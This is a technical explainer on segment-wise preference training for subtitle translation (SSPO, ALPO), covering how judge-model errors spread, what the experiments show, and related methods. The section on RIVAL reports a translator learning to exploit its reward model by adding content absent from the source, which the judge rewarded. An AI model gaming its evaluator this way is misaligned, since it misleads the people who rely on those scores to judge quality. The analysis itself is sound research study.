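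Using a separate model from the same family reduces these risks but does not remove them, since Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-14B may make some of the same errors. For the final evaluation, Cui and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Instant as judges. A translator that had only learned to get high scores from Qwen3-14B would have no particular advantage with those three, except where all four judges share the same bias.

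## How judge errors spread from one segment to the next

A judge model's score has two uses in segment-wise sampling. It determines which versions of a line become chosen and rejected, and it determines which version goes into the prefix for the rest of the file. A mistake can therefore do three kinds of damage:

- A *label error* swaps a pair, so that the worse version of a line becomes the chosen one.
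- A *prefix error* puts a poor version into the prefix, so the model writes every later line after it.
- A *systematic bias* repeats the same mistake in line after line, for instance by always favouring the longer version.

Suppose a detective tells her partner that she'll be home late, and the judge prefers "I shall return at a late hour" to "Don't wait up". The stiff sentence is wrongly labeled as chosen, and it also enters the prefix, where its tone may carry over to the next lines. If the judge instead underrates a good candidate and the sampler rejects it, the error affects only that pair, because rejected lines never enter the shared prefix.

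### Counting the wrong pairs

If a judge gets each pair wrong with 10% probability, independently of the others, a file of 35 lines contains 3.5 wrong pairs on average. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁵, or 97.5%.

Almost every file therefore has a wrong pair, but this is less serious than it sounds. The other 31.5 pairs are right, and each has its own term in the loss. Random label errors mainly weaken the training signal. For a type of pair that the judge gets wrong with probability ε, the average loss is

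$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z)\;-\;\varepsilon\log\sigma(-z), \qquad z=\beta\Delta,$$

which is lowest where σ(z) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the initial push towards the better version is 80% as strong as with perfect labels, and it stops when σ reaches 0.9. The direction stays right as long as ε is below one half. This assumes that the model learns what similar pairs have in common. A model that memorises individual pairs will learn the wrong ones too, which is a greater risk for SSPO, with its four passes through the data, than for ALPO, with one.

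Errors in the prefix affect more lines. If the sampler keeps a poor version of one line in ten, the probability that line i has no poor lines before it is 0.9^(i−1). Summed over the file's 35 lines, this gives fewer than 10 such lines on average, so about 25 lines follow at least one poor line.

The judge's errors don't compound. The share of poor lines in the prefix stays at about a tenth however long the file is. When both versions of a later line share a prefix, they follow the same poor lines, so the comparison between them is still fair. The model learns which version is better after a somewhat unusual beginning. A file twice as long has twice as many wrong pairs but the same error rate per line.

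With separate prefixes, judge errors also distort later comparisons. If the good pass keeps a poor line by mistake, that line comes before the later chosen versions but not before the rejected ones. If the bad pass also keeps a good version of the same line, the rejected versions get the better prefix. When each pass makes mistakes on 10% of lines, only about 5 of the 35 lines have no mistakes in either prefix.

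### When errors compound

Errors compound if one mistake makes the next more likely. In the following table, the assumed error rate is 10% after a correct choice and varies after a wrong one.

| Error rate after a wrong choice | Expected errors in 35 lines |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 3.5 |
| 30% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 90% | 15.5 |
| 100% (no recovery) | 26.2 |

The increase is modest unless the loop rarely recovers. A classic result about imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, is based on the case without recovery. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied the same kind of mismatch as exposure bias. In a racing game they used as one of their tests, a car that drifts towards the edge of the track reaches positions that a good driver's recordings don't contain, so it is likely to steer badly there too.

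If a learner that imitates an expert makes mistakes with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that this mistake can affect. For 35 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is about 12, compared with 0.35 expected errors if they are independent. At a 10% error rate, the bound is 122.5, which is useless for a 35-line file because the total cost can't exceed 35.

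Some of the conditions behind this result hold for segment-wise sampling and others don't:

- **Output becomes input.** This holds, both while the sampler builds the prefix and when the trained model translates a new file.
- **Costs add up over the steps.** This also holds, since the goal is the sum of the segment scores.
- **The expert always acts the same way.** *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that Ross and Bagnell's analysis uses a deterministic expert. A subtitle line has many good translations, so a different choice needn't be a mistake.
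- **A mistake can spoil everything after it.** The bound allows for this worst case, but it is unlikely in subtitles because the next source line is in the prompt whatever the model wrote before. In a mathematical solution, a wrong number can ruin all the later steps.

ALPO's judge is also partly protected from earlier mistakes because its prompt leaves out the earlier translations. A poor line can affect its judgments only indirectly, by changing which candidates the SFT model generates next. Including the earlier translations would help the judge detect more inconsistencies between lines, but earlier mistakes could then affect its judgments directly.

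### What happens when the judge is weak

The best evidence about imperfect judges comes from a task without prefixes. In *Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges*, Kalisch, Seibold and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline organs in chest X-rays and heart scans. For each image, the model produced a set of candidate outlines, and a second segmentation model acted as the judge, ranking them by how well they matched its own outline. The researchers varied the judge's reliability by training it on more or fewer labelled images. For example, the weak X-ray judge was trained on three images and the strong one on six.

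They then compared two ways of forming pairs. One always chose the judge's top candidate and rejected a random lower-ranked one, while the other also picked the chosen candidate at random. The table shows results for the weaker of two starting models. Accuracy is the overlap with the correct outline, where 1 is a perfect match. "Best" is the highest result on test images, and "late" is the average over the last six rounds on validation images.

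| | Top choice: best | Top choice: late | Random choice: best | Random choice: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, weak judge | 0.604 | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.594 |
| X-rays, strong judge | 0.696 | 0.679 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| Heart scans, weak judge | 0.601 | 0.482 | 0.624 | 0.495 |
| Heart scans, strong judge | 0.716 | 0.695 | 0.704 | 0.595 |

Before preference training, the models scored 0.558 on X-rays and 0.573 on heart scans. Taking the top choice was better than choosing randomly on every measure with a strong judge, but slightly worse with a weak one. With the weak judge, continued training on heart scans lowered the score by more than earlier training had raised it. But random choice doesn't reliably help with a weak judge. When a better starting model trained on heart scans with one, random choice ended at 0.568 and the top choice at 0.645.

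The number of wrongly ordered pairs explains little of the difference in improvement between judges. On X-rays, the weak judge put 11% of the pairs in the wrong order and the strong judge 7%, yet the strong judge produced three times the improvement. The judges differed more in how bad their mistakes were. Averaged over all images, the accuracy lost when the judge's favourite was worse than the model's own outline was ten times as large with the weak judge. A few large misjudgements may therefore matter more than many small ones.

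Kalisch and colleagues also tracked the amount of harmful training signal from wrong pairs, which grew during training with standard DPO. The model being trained generated the candidates, so after learning from wrong pairs it also generated the next candidates. Their method limits the influence of pairs whose outlines differ over a large area. With the weak judge, it raised results late in training to 0.619 on X-rays and 0.581 on heart scans.

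A more general correction, rDPO, did not help. It is one of several DPO variants meant for unreliable labels, and it adjusts the loss for labels that flip at random. Its late results with the weak judge were 0.562 and 0.491, almost the same as standard DPO. This is probably because a judge model's mistakes cluster on the kinds of image it interprets poorly instead of occurring at random, so no single flip rate describes them.

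Judge errors are a risk for ALPO because its line-specific β favours large score gaps. If the judge gives 95 to a fluent invention and 60 to an accurate line, the gap will probably be among the largest in the file, and the misranked pair will have one of the strongest effects on training. Capping the gap would limit this effect.

In a translation experiment, the effect of data selection also depended on the judge. *Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training* (2026) compared a fixed judge with one that works as an agent. With the agent judge, training on hard examples instead of random ones raised the human evaluation score from 92.04 to 92.65. With the fixed judge, it lowered the score from 91.63 to 91.32. The differences are small, but they fit the pattern that selecting data more aggressively helps only when the judge is good.

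### Bias and the drifting translator

Random errors in a judge's scores average out over a large dataset, but a bias does not. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, their average over 10,000 lines is typically within about 0.1 points of zero, while a 2-point bonus for longer lines remains 2 points. The bias also carries over to later lines, because a prefix of long lines leads the model to write longer candidates, and the judge again picks the longest.

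A translation model can also learn to exploit a judge's weakness. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English, ten sentences at a time. They first trained a reward model to tell GPT-4o's translations from the untrained translator's, which it did with 99.5% accuracy, and then used it as a fixed judge for reinforcement learning.

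The reward rose throughout training, but by GPT-4o's ratings the translations first came closer to the strong ones and then fell further behind. The translator had started adding content that wasn't in the source, and the reward model scored it highly. After this first round, the translator averaged 3.26 on GPT-4o's scale, below the 3.46 of a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The reward model was 99.5% accurate on the untrained translator's mistakes, but the trained translator made different ones.

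To correct this, *RIVAL* retrains the reward model before each new round on the translator's latest output and some older output. The average score from GPT-4o rose to 3.68 after the next round, then fell to 3.53 after another. COMETKiwi, a separate translation metric, rose slightly in that last round, so quality may not have fallen. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that served as the standard, so it isn't a fully independent evaluator.

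In tests on standard translation benchmarks, Li, Yu and colleagues had the reward model also predict BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation. From Chinese to English, BLEU rose from 29.5 to 33.4 over three rounds, whereas without the BLEU prediction it fell from 28.3 to 26.7. The reference kept the wording from drifting. COMETKiwi, an estimate of translation quality, ended almost equally high either way, at 73.6 and 73.3.

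SSPO and ALPO are less exposed to this kind of drift because they score all their candidates before preference training, so the translator gets no feedback from the judge on new outputs. It can still learn a bias from the stored pairs and produce outputs more biased than any of the examples. In the ALPO paper, Cui and colleagues found that vividness kept rising with more training data, while accuracy rose at first and then fell as the model began to hallucinate, so they stopped at 75 steps. The evaluation used separate judges, so the gain in vividness was probably real, but it came with invented content.

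### Which safeguards help against which errors

Neither the SSPO paper nor the ALPO paper deliberately adds judge errors to the sampling loop and measures the effect. The verdicts in this table are therefore based on how each safeguard works and on experiments from related tasks.

| Safeguard | Label errors | Prefix errors | Systematic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the top three | slightly harmful | helps if the top score is often a fluke | little help |
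| Gate | removes some near-ties | no help | no help |
| Separate quality filter | helps with faults it can detect | the same | limits the damage |
| Mixed prefixes | no help | partial help | no help with the labels |
| Several judges | helps | helps | helps only where their biases differ |
| Human references as candidates | little help | supplies better lines | no help if the same judge scores them |
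| Refreshing the judge | no help within one round | no help within one round | helps against newly exploited flaws |

If the judge's errors are random and normally distributed, taking its top-scoring candidate is better than choosing at random among its top three. Among 15 candidates, the top score is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top three average 1.3. A random pick therefore loses about a quarter of the expected gain in quality, however reliable the judge is. Random choice helps when the very highest scores are suspect. If one candidate in every set exploits a flaw in the judge and always ranks first, always taking the top candidate puts the flawed one into the prefix 35 times, while choosing at random among the top three does so about 12 times.

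There is little direct evidence on which selection rule is better. *Hermes the Polyglot* (2026) describes a close relative of ALPO that always keeps the top candidate and rejects the lowest-scoring one. Its vividness scores for translation from English into German, French and Chinese are identical to ALPO's, so comparing the two papers can't settle this. *CRPO* (2025) found that keeping only the translations with the highest rewards worked worse than a sampling method that also admitted others, possibly because this restriction reduced variety. But that experiment also took the rejected translation from the top group, so the pairs may have been too close in reward.

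Random error in the judge's scores can get a line through a gate even when its candidates are equally good. The scores of 15 equally good candidates typically span about 3.5 times the standard deviation of that error, so a standard deviation of only 1.5 points is enough to carry the line past ALPO's five-point threshold. A line that fails the gate still enters the prefix.

SSPO's quality filter is useful because it measures something other than the main score. But it always removes the worst fifth of candidates, so it keeps bad ones when most of the set is bad. A minimum score would fix this. A similar filter for accuracy might also have let ALPO train longer before its accuracy fell.

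With 15 distinct candidates, a wrongly chosen line appears in ALPO's mixed training prefix about 25% of the time at the start of training and 63% at the end. When mixing replaces the line, it uses a random candidate, which may be no better. Mixing also doesn't change the later candidates, which the sampler has already drawn with the wrong line in their prefix.

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces only the errors that the judges don't share. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges reduces the standard deviation of the error by 21%, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 29%. When Kalisch and colleagues replaced their weak judge with a panel of five models, the late result on X-rays rose from 0.565 to 0.591. A single model that they trained to predict the overlap score reached 0.585, so most of that gain may not have come from averaging.

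In ALPO, the judge ranks a professional reference translation alongside the other candidates. If the judge undervalues it, the sampler can mark it as the rejected version. A developer could instead use the translation to check the judge, by counting how often the judge ranks it near the bottom and having a person read those cases. Some low rankings will be fair, because professional subtitlers work from the video and may write lines that look odd without it.

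Refreshing the judge matters once a developer samples again from the updated translator, as in *RIVAL*. ALPO's judge works from a prompt and has no training data to renew, so refreshing it would mean changing its prompt or model after people have examined the translator's latest output.

SSPO would be a good place to test the three errors separately, because it measures durations and the experimenter would know which mistakes were artificial. Swapping 10% of the stored pairs would test label errors without new sampling. Putting the worst-timed candidate into the prefix on 10% of lines, while leaving the labels correct, would test prefix errors. Subtracting a tenth of a second from every candidate's measured duration would test a bias, because the program would then favour lines that run slightly too long.

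## Results in subtitle translation and dubbing

Cui and colleagues trained three base models with SSPO and tested them on four television series held out from training. They scored the translations with the same speech service and duration penalty they had used to select the training pairs. From Chinese to English, SSPO lowered the average penalty of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.423 to 0.272. Professional subtitles averaged 0.501 on the same series, and GPT-4o, prompted to match the original durations, averaged 0.417. VideoDubber, an older translation model with built-in length control, had the best score of the other systems, 0.344.

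SSPO clearly improves timing by this measure. The researchers also trained two of the base models in other ways to find out which part of the method causes the improvement.

### SSPO against whole-response training and PPO

The table gives the average duration penalty, where lower is better.

| Training | Qwen2.5-14B, English | Qwen2.5-14B, Thai | GLM-4-9B, English | GLM-4-9B, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
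| SFT only | 0.423 | 0.362 | 0.428 | 0.360 |
| Whole-response pairs, DPO loss | 0.408 | 0.369 | 0.432 | 0.358 |
| Separate prefixes, DPO loss | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.431 | 0.360 |
| PPO | 0.315 | 0.237 | 0.323 | 0.301 |
| SSPO | 0.272 | 0.198 | 0.283 | 0.254 |

Segment-wise sampling did not improve results by itself. The control with separate prefixes, which samples line by line, scored within 0.004 of the control with ordinary whole-response pairs, and neither clearly beat the SFT model. Only SSPO, which uses a shared prefix and a separate loss term for each line, improved results.

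SSPO makes both changes at once, and neither subtitle paper tests the prefix alone, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Another missing test would apply the line-by-line loss to ordinary complete translations and use the line scores to decide which version of each line is better. If this method performed nearly as well as SSPO, the slow sampling loop would be unnecessary.

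PPO achieved 56% to 76% of SSPO's improvement. It uses no preference pairs but rewards each translated line separately, which suggests that line-level feedback accounts for much of the benefit. Cui and colleagues attribute SSPO's lead to the clear metric, which lets SSPO train directly towards the best-timed candidate, while PPO improves gradually.

The whole-response controls may also have had too little training. SSPO trained on 10,000 lines in batches of 64 for four passes, which is about 625 updates. The controls had about 600 whole-response pairs, which would make about 38 updates if their batches also held 64 pairs. GLM-4-9B's control results hardly differ from its SFT results, as one would expect if training had barely changed the model. A fairer control would match the number of updates or try several learning rates.

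Some of the Qwen penalties for English are also too low to fit the other figures in the same table. After whole-response training, 54.0% of lines were too long, by an average of 0.508 seconds, and 25.4% were too short, by an average of 0.376 seconds. The exponential penalty curves upwards, so its average over the long lines is at least e^0.508 − 1. The overall average must therefore be at least

$$0.540\,(e^{0.508}-1) + 0.254 \times 0.376 \approx 0.45,$$

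not 0.408. By the same calculation, the control with separate prefixes should be at least 0.44, PPO 0.32 and SSPO 0.28. The order of the methods doesn't change, but both whole-response controls probably made Qwen's English timing slightly worse.

### Fewer long lines, more short ones

The next table shows how the durations of individual lines changed for Qwen2.5-14B, since the average penalty doesn't show this. A line counts as well timed if it is within a tenth of a second of the source.

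| | English: SFT | English: SSPO | Thai: SFT | Thai: SSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | 20.0% | 34.4% | 18.2% | 38.6% |
| Well timed | 20.2% | 24.9% | 26.4% | 36.1% |
| Too long | 59.8% | 40.6% | 55.4% | 25.3% |

In English, the share of lines that were too long fell by 19 percentage points. The share that were too short rose by 14 points, so the share that were well timed rose by only 5. Three-quarters of the English lines still differ from the source duration by more than a tenth of a second.

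With SSPO, the average timing error, whether lines ran long or short, fell from about 0.34 to 0.27 seconds, assuming that well-timed lines are off by 0.05 seconds on average. This is a drop of about a fifth, while the reported penalty fell by more than a third. Before SSPO, English lines ran about 0.19 seconds too long on average. Afterwards, the errors from long and short lines almost cancelled out. So SSPO mostly shortened the translations overall and did less to fit each line to its source.

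The lopsided penalty encourages this. A line half a second too long has a penalty of 0.65, and one half a second too short has a penalty of 0.5. Replacing the first with the second lowers the penalty even though the timing is no closer, and it may well be an improvement for a dubbing studio.

But the shape of the penalty can explain only a small part of the shift. If a model's timing errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the average penalty is lowest when the typical line is just 0.045 seconds short. A bigger cause is probably that the model has no direct information about how long a line takes to speak. When most candidates run long, the rejected version is usually the longer one, so the model can satisfy most pairs by shortening every line, including those that already fitted.

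SSPO can also lengthen translations. In Spanish-to-Chinese translation, it reduced the share of lines that were too short from 91.8% with the SFT model to 84.8%, and the average penalty from 0.622 to 0.447. In Chinese-to-Spanish translation, the penalty fell from 1.320 to 0.644, although 69.6% of lines were still too long.

### An upper bound that models can beat

Cui and colleagues compare these results with an "alignment bound", the average penalty of all the chosen lines in the sampled training data, which is 0.220 for English and 0.203 for Thai. They describe it as a limit that training can approach but not reach, but Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.198 in Thai. Across three models and four translation directions, 5 of the 12 SSPO results were below the bound, including all three from Spanish to Chinese.

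This is possible because the bound only measures the best-timed of the SFT model's 20 attempts at each line, and preference training can make the model write shorter lines than it did in those attempts. In Thai, 40.4% of the chosen lines were too long, compared with 25.3% of the trained model's lines.

The trained model didn't time more lines correctly, though. Half of the chosen Thai lines were within a tenth of a second of the source, compared with 36.1% after SSPO. The model scored better on the penalty because it wrote fewer long lines. The bound also comes from the programmes used for training, whose dialogue may be easier or harder to match than the dialogue in the four test series.

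The bound is more useful as an estimate of how well the sampling loop could do at translation time, without preference training. For English, picking the best of 20 attempts might give a penalty of about 0.22, which is lower than SSPO's. But each line would then need 20 translations and up to 20 speech recordings, while the trained model needs one translation and no recordings.

### Whether better timing costs quality

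Shortening a translation can remove part of its meaning, so Cui and colleagues asked people to compare SSPO's translations with others. They employed four evaluators with degrees in translation for each of two translation directions. In each task, an evaluator compared two translations of 200 passages, 20 lines each, and chose the better one or marked no significant difference.

In Chinese-to-English translation, evaluators preferred the SSPO version of Qwen2.5-14B overall in 24% of passages, preferred the SFT model in 26%, and rated them equal in 50%. For accuracy, they preferred SSPO in 23% and SFT in 29%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But SSPO was slightly behind on all four questions (accuracy, naturalness, vividness and overall quality) for both Qwen and GLM, which fits the expectation that shorter lines lose some information. In Spanish-to-Chinese translation,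 where SSPO lengthens the lines, it was slightly ahead in seven of the eight comparisons.

Eight evaluators each did eight of the study's 64 tasks, so only one person judged each comparison. The evaluators compared translations, not dubbed scenes. The experiments don't show whether viewers would notice the better timing, or whether the timing would still be better with an actor instead of a synthetic voice.

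### ALPO's gains in vividness

Cui and colleagues tested ALPO on Qwen2.5-14B in six translation directions, with about 70,000 test lines in each. The table shows the average vividness score from three judges (DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Instant). The last column shows the highest score among the other models. GPT-5 Thinking had the highest score in every direction except Korean to Chinese, where DeepSeek-R1 did.

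| Direction | SFT | ALPO | Professional subtitles | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 64.4 | 74.8 | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| English to French | 67.7 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 75.8 |
| English to Chinese | 59.1 | 76.6 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Korean to Chinese | 53.9 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| Chinese to English | 54.8 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 75.2 |
| Chinese to Thai | 66.0 | 74.2 | 66.3 | 73.0 |

ALPO raised vividness by 8 to 27 points and came first in every direction. Each of the three judges ranked it first in all six directions, except that GPT-5 Instant tied it with GPT-5 Thinking in Thai. Accuracy and naturalness also improved over the SFT model in every direction, with accuracy rising by 3 to 8 points.

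The table shows that preference training raised a 14-billion-parameter model above much larger ones on this measure. The other models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show how ALPO compares with the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026.

People also preferred ALPO's output to that of its SFT model. In English-to-Chinese translation, they found ALPO's output more vivid in 38% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 21%, with 41% ties. The next table compares these preferences (win:tie:loss for ALPO) with ALPO's lead in the judges' vividness scores.

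| ALPO compared with | English to Chinese: judges' lead | People | Chinese to Thai: judges' lead | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 17.5 | 38:41:21 | 8.2 | 39:42:19 |
| GPT-4o | 16.8 | 29:51:20 | 6.3 | 36:37:27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8 | 22:58:20 | 3.2 | 28:50:22 |
| Professional subtitles | 5.1 | 32:42:26 | 7.9 | 32:39:29 |

People and judges agree on the direction of all eight differences, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. They agree less on its size. From English to Chinese, ALPO leads DeepSeek-R1 by almost 6 points according to the judges, but the two are nearly tied among people.

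The Thai results suggest that the judges undervalue professional subtitles. The judges scored the professional subtitles and the SFT model almost equally, at 66.3 and 66.0. People preferred ALPO to the SFT model by two to one, but barely preferred it to the professional subtitles. The evidence that ALPO writes more vividly than human translators is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it improves on the SFT model it started from.

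### The same controls with a different result

The ALPO paper repeats the comparison with whole-response DPO and PPO, and adds two methods that work on individual tokens. TDPO controls how far the model moves from the reference model at each token, and TIS-DPO weights each token by its estimated importance. The table gives vividness scores.

| Training | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
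| SFT only | 59.2 | 54.9 |
| Whole-response pairs, DPO loss | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Separate prefixes, DPO loss | 69.4 | 68.4 |
| Separate prefixes, TDPO | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Separate prefixes, TIS-DPO | 65.9 | 62.4 |
| PPO | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| ALPO | 76.6 | 81.6 |

In subtitle translation, segment-wise sampling helped even without a segment-wise loss. With separate prefixes and a whole-response loss, the model achieved 59% of ALPO's gain from English to Chinese and 51% from Chinese to English, compared with 24% and 20% for whole-response pairs. The SSPO paper's results therefore can't be generalized to mean that segment-wise sampling is always useless without a segment-wise loss.

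The different qualities being trained may explain part of the contrast. Vividness is partly a matter of style, which is fairly easy to learn from comparing complete texts when every chosen line is expressive and every rejected line is flat. Correct timing depends more on the individual source line, since one translation may need to be shorter and the next longer. ALPO also set aside far more text for sampling, so its whole-response controls may have had more pairs to learn from. No experiment separates these explanations.

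The two token-level methods, TDPO and TIS-DPO, both did worse than ordinary DPO with separate prefixes, so a finer-grained loss isn't automatically better. Both methods still compare complete responses, then adjust how individual tokens contribute.

ALPO's remaining lead over the separate-prefix control is 7 points in one direction and 13 in the other. This lead again combines the effects of the shared prefix, the line-by-line loss and ALPO's other additions.

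Cui and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per line in Chinese-to-English translation. Quality rose with more candidates and levelled off at about 12, which suggests that sampling many more than the 15 they used would waste computing power. ALPO also worked with smaller base models. From English to Chinese, Llama3.1-8B reached a vividness score of 72.3 and GLM-4-9B 74.4. Cui and colleagues compared both models with the SFT version of Qwen2.5-14B, not with the models' own SFT versions, so the exact gains are unknown.

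### A test outside translation

To see whether the method works on another task, Cui and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for SOTOPIA, a benchmark of role-played social situations. Two characters with private goals talk, for example to negotiate a deal, and the benchmark scores how well each one reaches its goal and how their relationship changes. A segment is one turn in the conversation.

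GPT-4o first finds a turn that matters for the goal and could have gone better. Starting there, the model samples five responses for each turn, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. The scoring gives the goal more weight than the relationship. A filter skips turns that contain little more than pleasantries.

This version has no diversity weight or prefix mixing and uses the same β for every turn, so it resembles SSPO more than full ALPO. The table compares it with DPO and with SDPO, a method Kong and colleagues designed for this kind of dialogue.

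| Score | Imitation only | DPO | SDPO | ALPO, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, talking to itself | 7.81 | 7.95 | 8.56 | 8.41 |
| Goal, talking to GPT-4o | 7.53 | 7.80 | 8.13 | 8.21 |
| Relationship, talking to itself | 3.05 | 3.28 | 3.69 | 3.56 |
| Relationship, talking to GPT-4o | 2.78 | 2.97 | 3.16 | 3.19 |

Simplified ALPO clearly beat DPO in both settings. It was behind SDPO in dialogues between the model and a copy of itself, and slightly ahead in dialogues with GPT-4o. The figures for the other methods come from Kong and colleagues' paper, so small gaps could reflect differences in conditions between the two studies. The sampling loop can therefore work outside subtitles, but the results don't show an advantage over a method built for the task.

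### How independent the evidence is

The SSPO and ALPO results are not fully independent, because the papers share five of their seven authors and all their subtitles come from one Chinese video platform, Youku. Cui and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The many thousands of lines in SSPO's test set come from only four series, and lines from the same series share characters, vocabulary and style.

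Both evaluations are also close to the training objective. SSPO's evaluation uses the same speech service as its training, and ALPO's three judges may share biases with the judge used in training. The human comparisons are therefore more persuasive than the large score differences, although they cover fewer systems and only two translation directions in each paper.

*Hermes the Polyglot* reports identical vividness scores, so it isn't independent confirmation. Cui and colleagues have released the code for both methods and the ALPO subtitle data, so another group could run the missing comparisons.

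Other researchers working on timed translation in 2026 have mostly used different training methods. *HOMURA* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Bilibili, another Chinese video platform, trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with one reward for quality and another for length. The length reward is highest when a translation's syllable count is within a target range, and falls when the translation is too long or too short. From Chinese to English, 89.6% of HOMURA's translations fell within the range, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5 when asked to be brief. The best result from choosing among several candidates was 67.6%.

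That experiment supports training a model to control length, but it doesn't compare the result with SSPO. *DuraS2ST* (2026) also uses GRPO to train a speech-to-speech translator, with a reward that balances duration against translation quality.

*X-Dubbing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites SSPO and uses preferences from synthesized speech, but it trains with ordinary whole-response DPO. Its French-to-English system translates clips of two to ten seconds. A speech model that follows the speaker's lip movements reads out several candidate translations. One candidate is preferred to another only if it is at least as good on every measure of translation quality, speaking rate and lip synchronization, and better on at least one.

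With DPO, speech was within 20% of the original duration in 97.1% of clips, up from 94.1%. The translation's BLEU score rose from 41.55 to 42.34, but the pauses matched the original slightly less well. Whole-response pairs can therefore improve timing, at least when the response is a short clip. A short clip is nearly a single segment, so better and worse segments have little chance to cancel each other out.

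Choi and colleagues also tested translating each segment of a clip separately, using the same pretrained models without the additional training. Compared with translating the whole clip at once, this improved the match between pauses from 0.129 to 0.578, where 1 is perfect. However, the translation score fell from 41.93 to 38.61 BLEU, because translation depended on the surrounding words even within ten seconds of speech.

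## Long documents, reasoning, image descriptions and agents

In a subtitle file, the source lines fix where each segment begins and ends, and a scorer can check each translation against its source line. Reports, worked solutions and conversations have no such lines, so a developer has to decide how long a segment should be and what makes one version better than another.

Researchers compare very different units of output. For long documents, *LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. For image descriptions, SENTINEL, the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares single sentences. For conversations, *SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares stretches of several turns. For agents that operate web pages, Verma (2026) recommends comparing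 single actions in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. For mathematics, Step-DPO (2024) compares single reasoning steps.

| Method | Segment | Scorer | What both versions follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongDPO | a passage of up to 2,048 tokens | a language model, on seven principles | the passages selected so far |
| Step-DPO | one reasoning step | the final answer | the correct steps before the first error |
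| SENTINEL | one sentence | two object detectors | earlier sentences without invented objects |
| SDPO | several turns of dialogue | a language model, on the whole conversation | the conversation before a weak turn |
| Verma's web agent | one action | a checker that passes or fails each step | the same page and goal |

### Passages of a long document

Ping and colleagues started from two models that others had already fine-tuned to write long texts, LongWriter-Llama (8 billion parameters) and LongWriter-Qwen (7 billion). They took 2,500 instructions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and built a four-layer tree of passages for each.

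1. The model writes four versions of the next passage.
2. Llama-3.1-70B, the judge model, rates each version from 1 to 5 on seven principles, such as factual accuracy, logical consistency, variety and readability. The average is the version's score.
3. The program checks the versions against facts stored from earlier passages and skips any version that contradicts them.
4. The best-scoring version that passes becomes the chosen passage. The program picks the rejected passage at random from the others.
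5. The judge extracts factual statements from the selected passage, and the program adds them to the store.

Each layer yields one pair, so an instruction yields at most four. The judge rates each passage as a continuation of the earlier ones, so it can detect repetition, which ALPO's judge can't. The fact store adds a second check on consistency, so if an early passage describes a lighthouse keeper as a widower, a later one that gives him a wife should fail. The store only keeps statements that don't conflict with the judge model's general knowledge. This suits reports better than fiction, which can legitimately include invented facts, such as a king who never existed.

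The best of four candidate passages may still be weak. If it scores 2.5 or less, the judge compares it with another candidate that did better on one of the principles, then writes a critique that suggests an improvement. The original model rewrites the passage using up to three of these suggestions.

The coarse baseline uses the same instructions but applies the same selection rule to complete responses. The model writes four responses, the best-scoring one becomes the chosen response, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the rejected one. The table shows average scores on LongBench-Write, where the length score measures how closely a text matches the requested length and GPT-4o grades the quality.

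| Training | Llama: length | Llama: quality | Qwen: length | Qwen: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.12 | 85.10 | 79.51 | 85.08 |
| Whole-response DPO | 85.55 | 85.66 | 81.30 | 85.07 |
| Segment pairs without critiques | 85.45 | 86.27 | 81.77 | 85.12 |
| Segment pairs with the model's own critiques | 85.17 | 86.96 | 81.73 | 87.20 |
| LongDPO | 87.38 | 88.28 | 83.54 | 88.54 |

LongDPO scores about 2.6 points higher on quality than whole-response DPO for Llama and 3.5 points higher for Qwen. The critiques account for about three-quarters of this lead for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen. Without them, segment pairs are only 0.6 points ahead of whole-response DPO for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen, and repeated grading of the same model varies by about half a point.

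The experiments lack a control in which weak complete responses are rewritten using the same critiques and then used for ordinary DPO training. Critiques may work better on a passage than on a full document, because a suggestion about 1,500 words is easier to follow than one about 6,000. If so, working in segments would account for some of the improvement, but the experiments don't test this.

Three features of LongDPO may explain why segment pairs add little by themselves. A passage can be nearly ten times as long as all the Chinese dialogue in a 35-line subtitle file, so good and bad sentences can cancel out within it. There are also only four segments, and under the earlier assumption of independent scores, pairing whole responses shrinks the score gap per segment only to a half, compared with a sixth when there are 35 segments. Finally, the two versions in each pair have fairly close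 scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four versions and a random one of the other three are about 1.4 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 2.3 in ALPO and 3.5 in SSPO.

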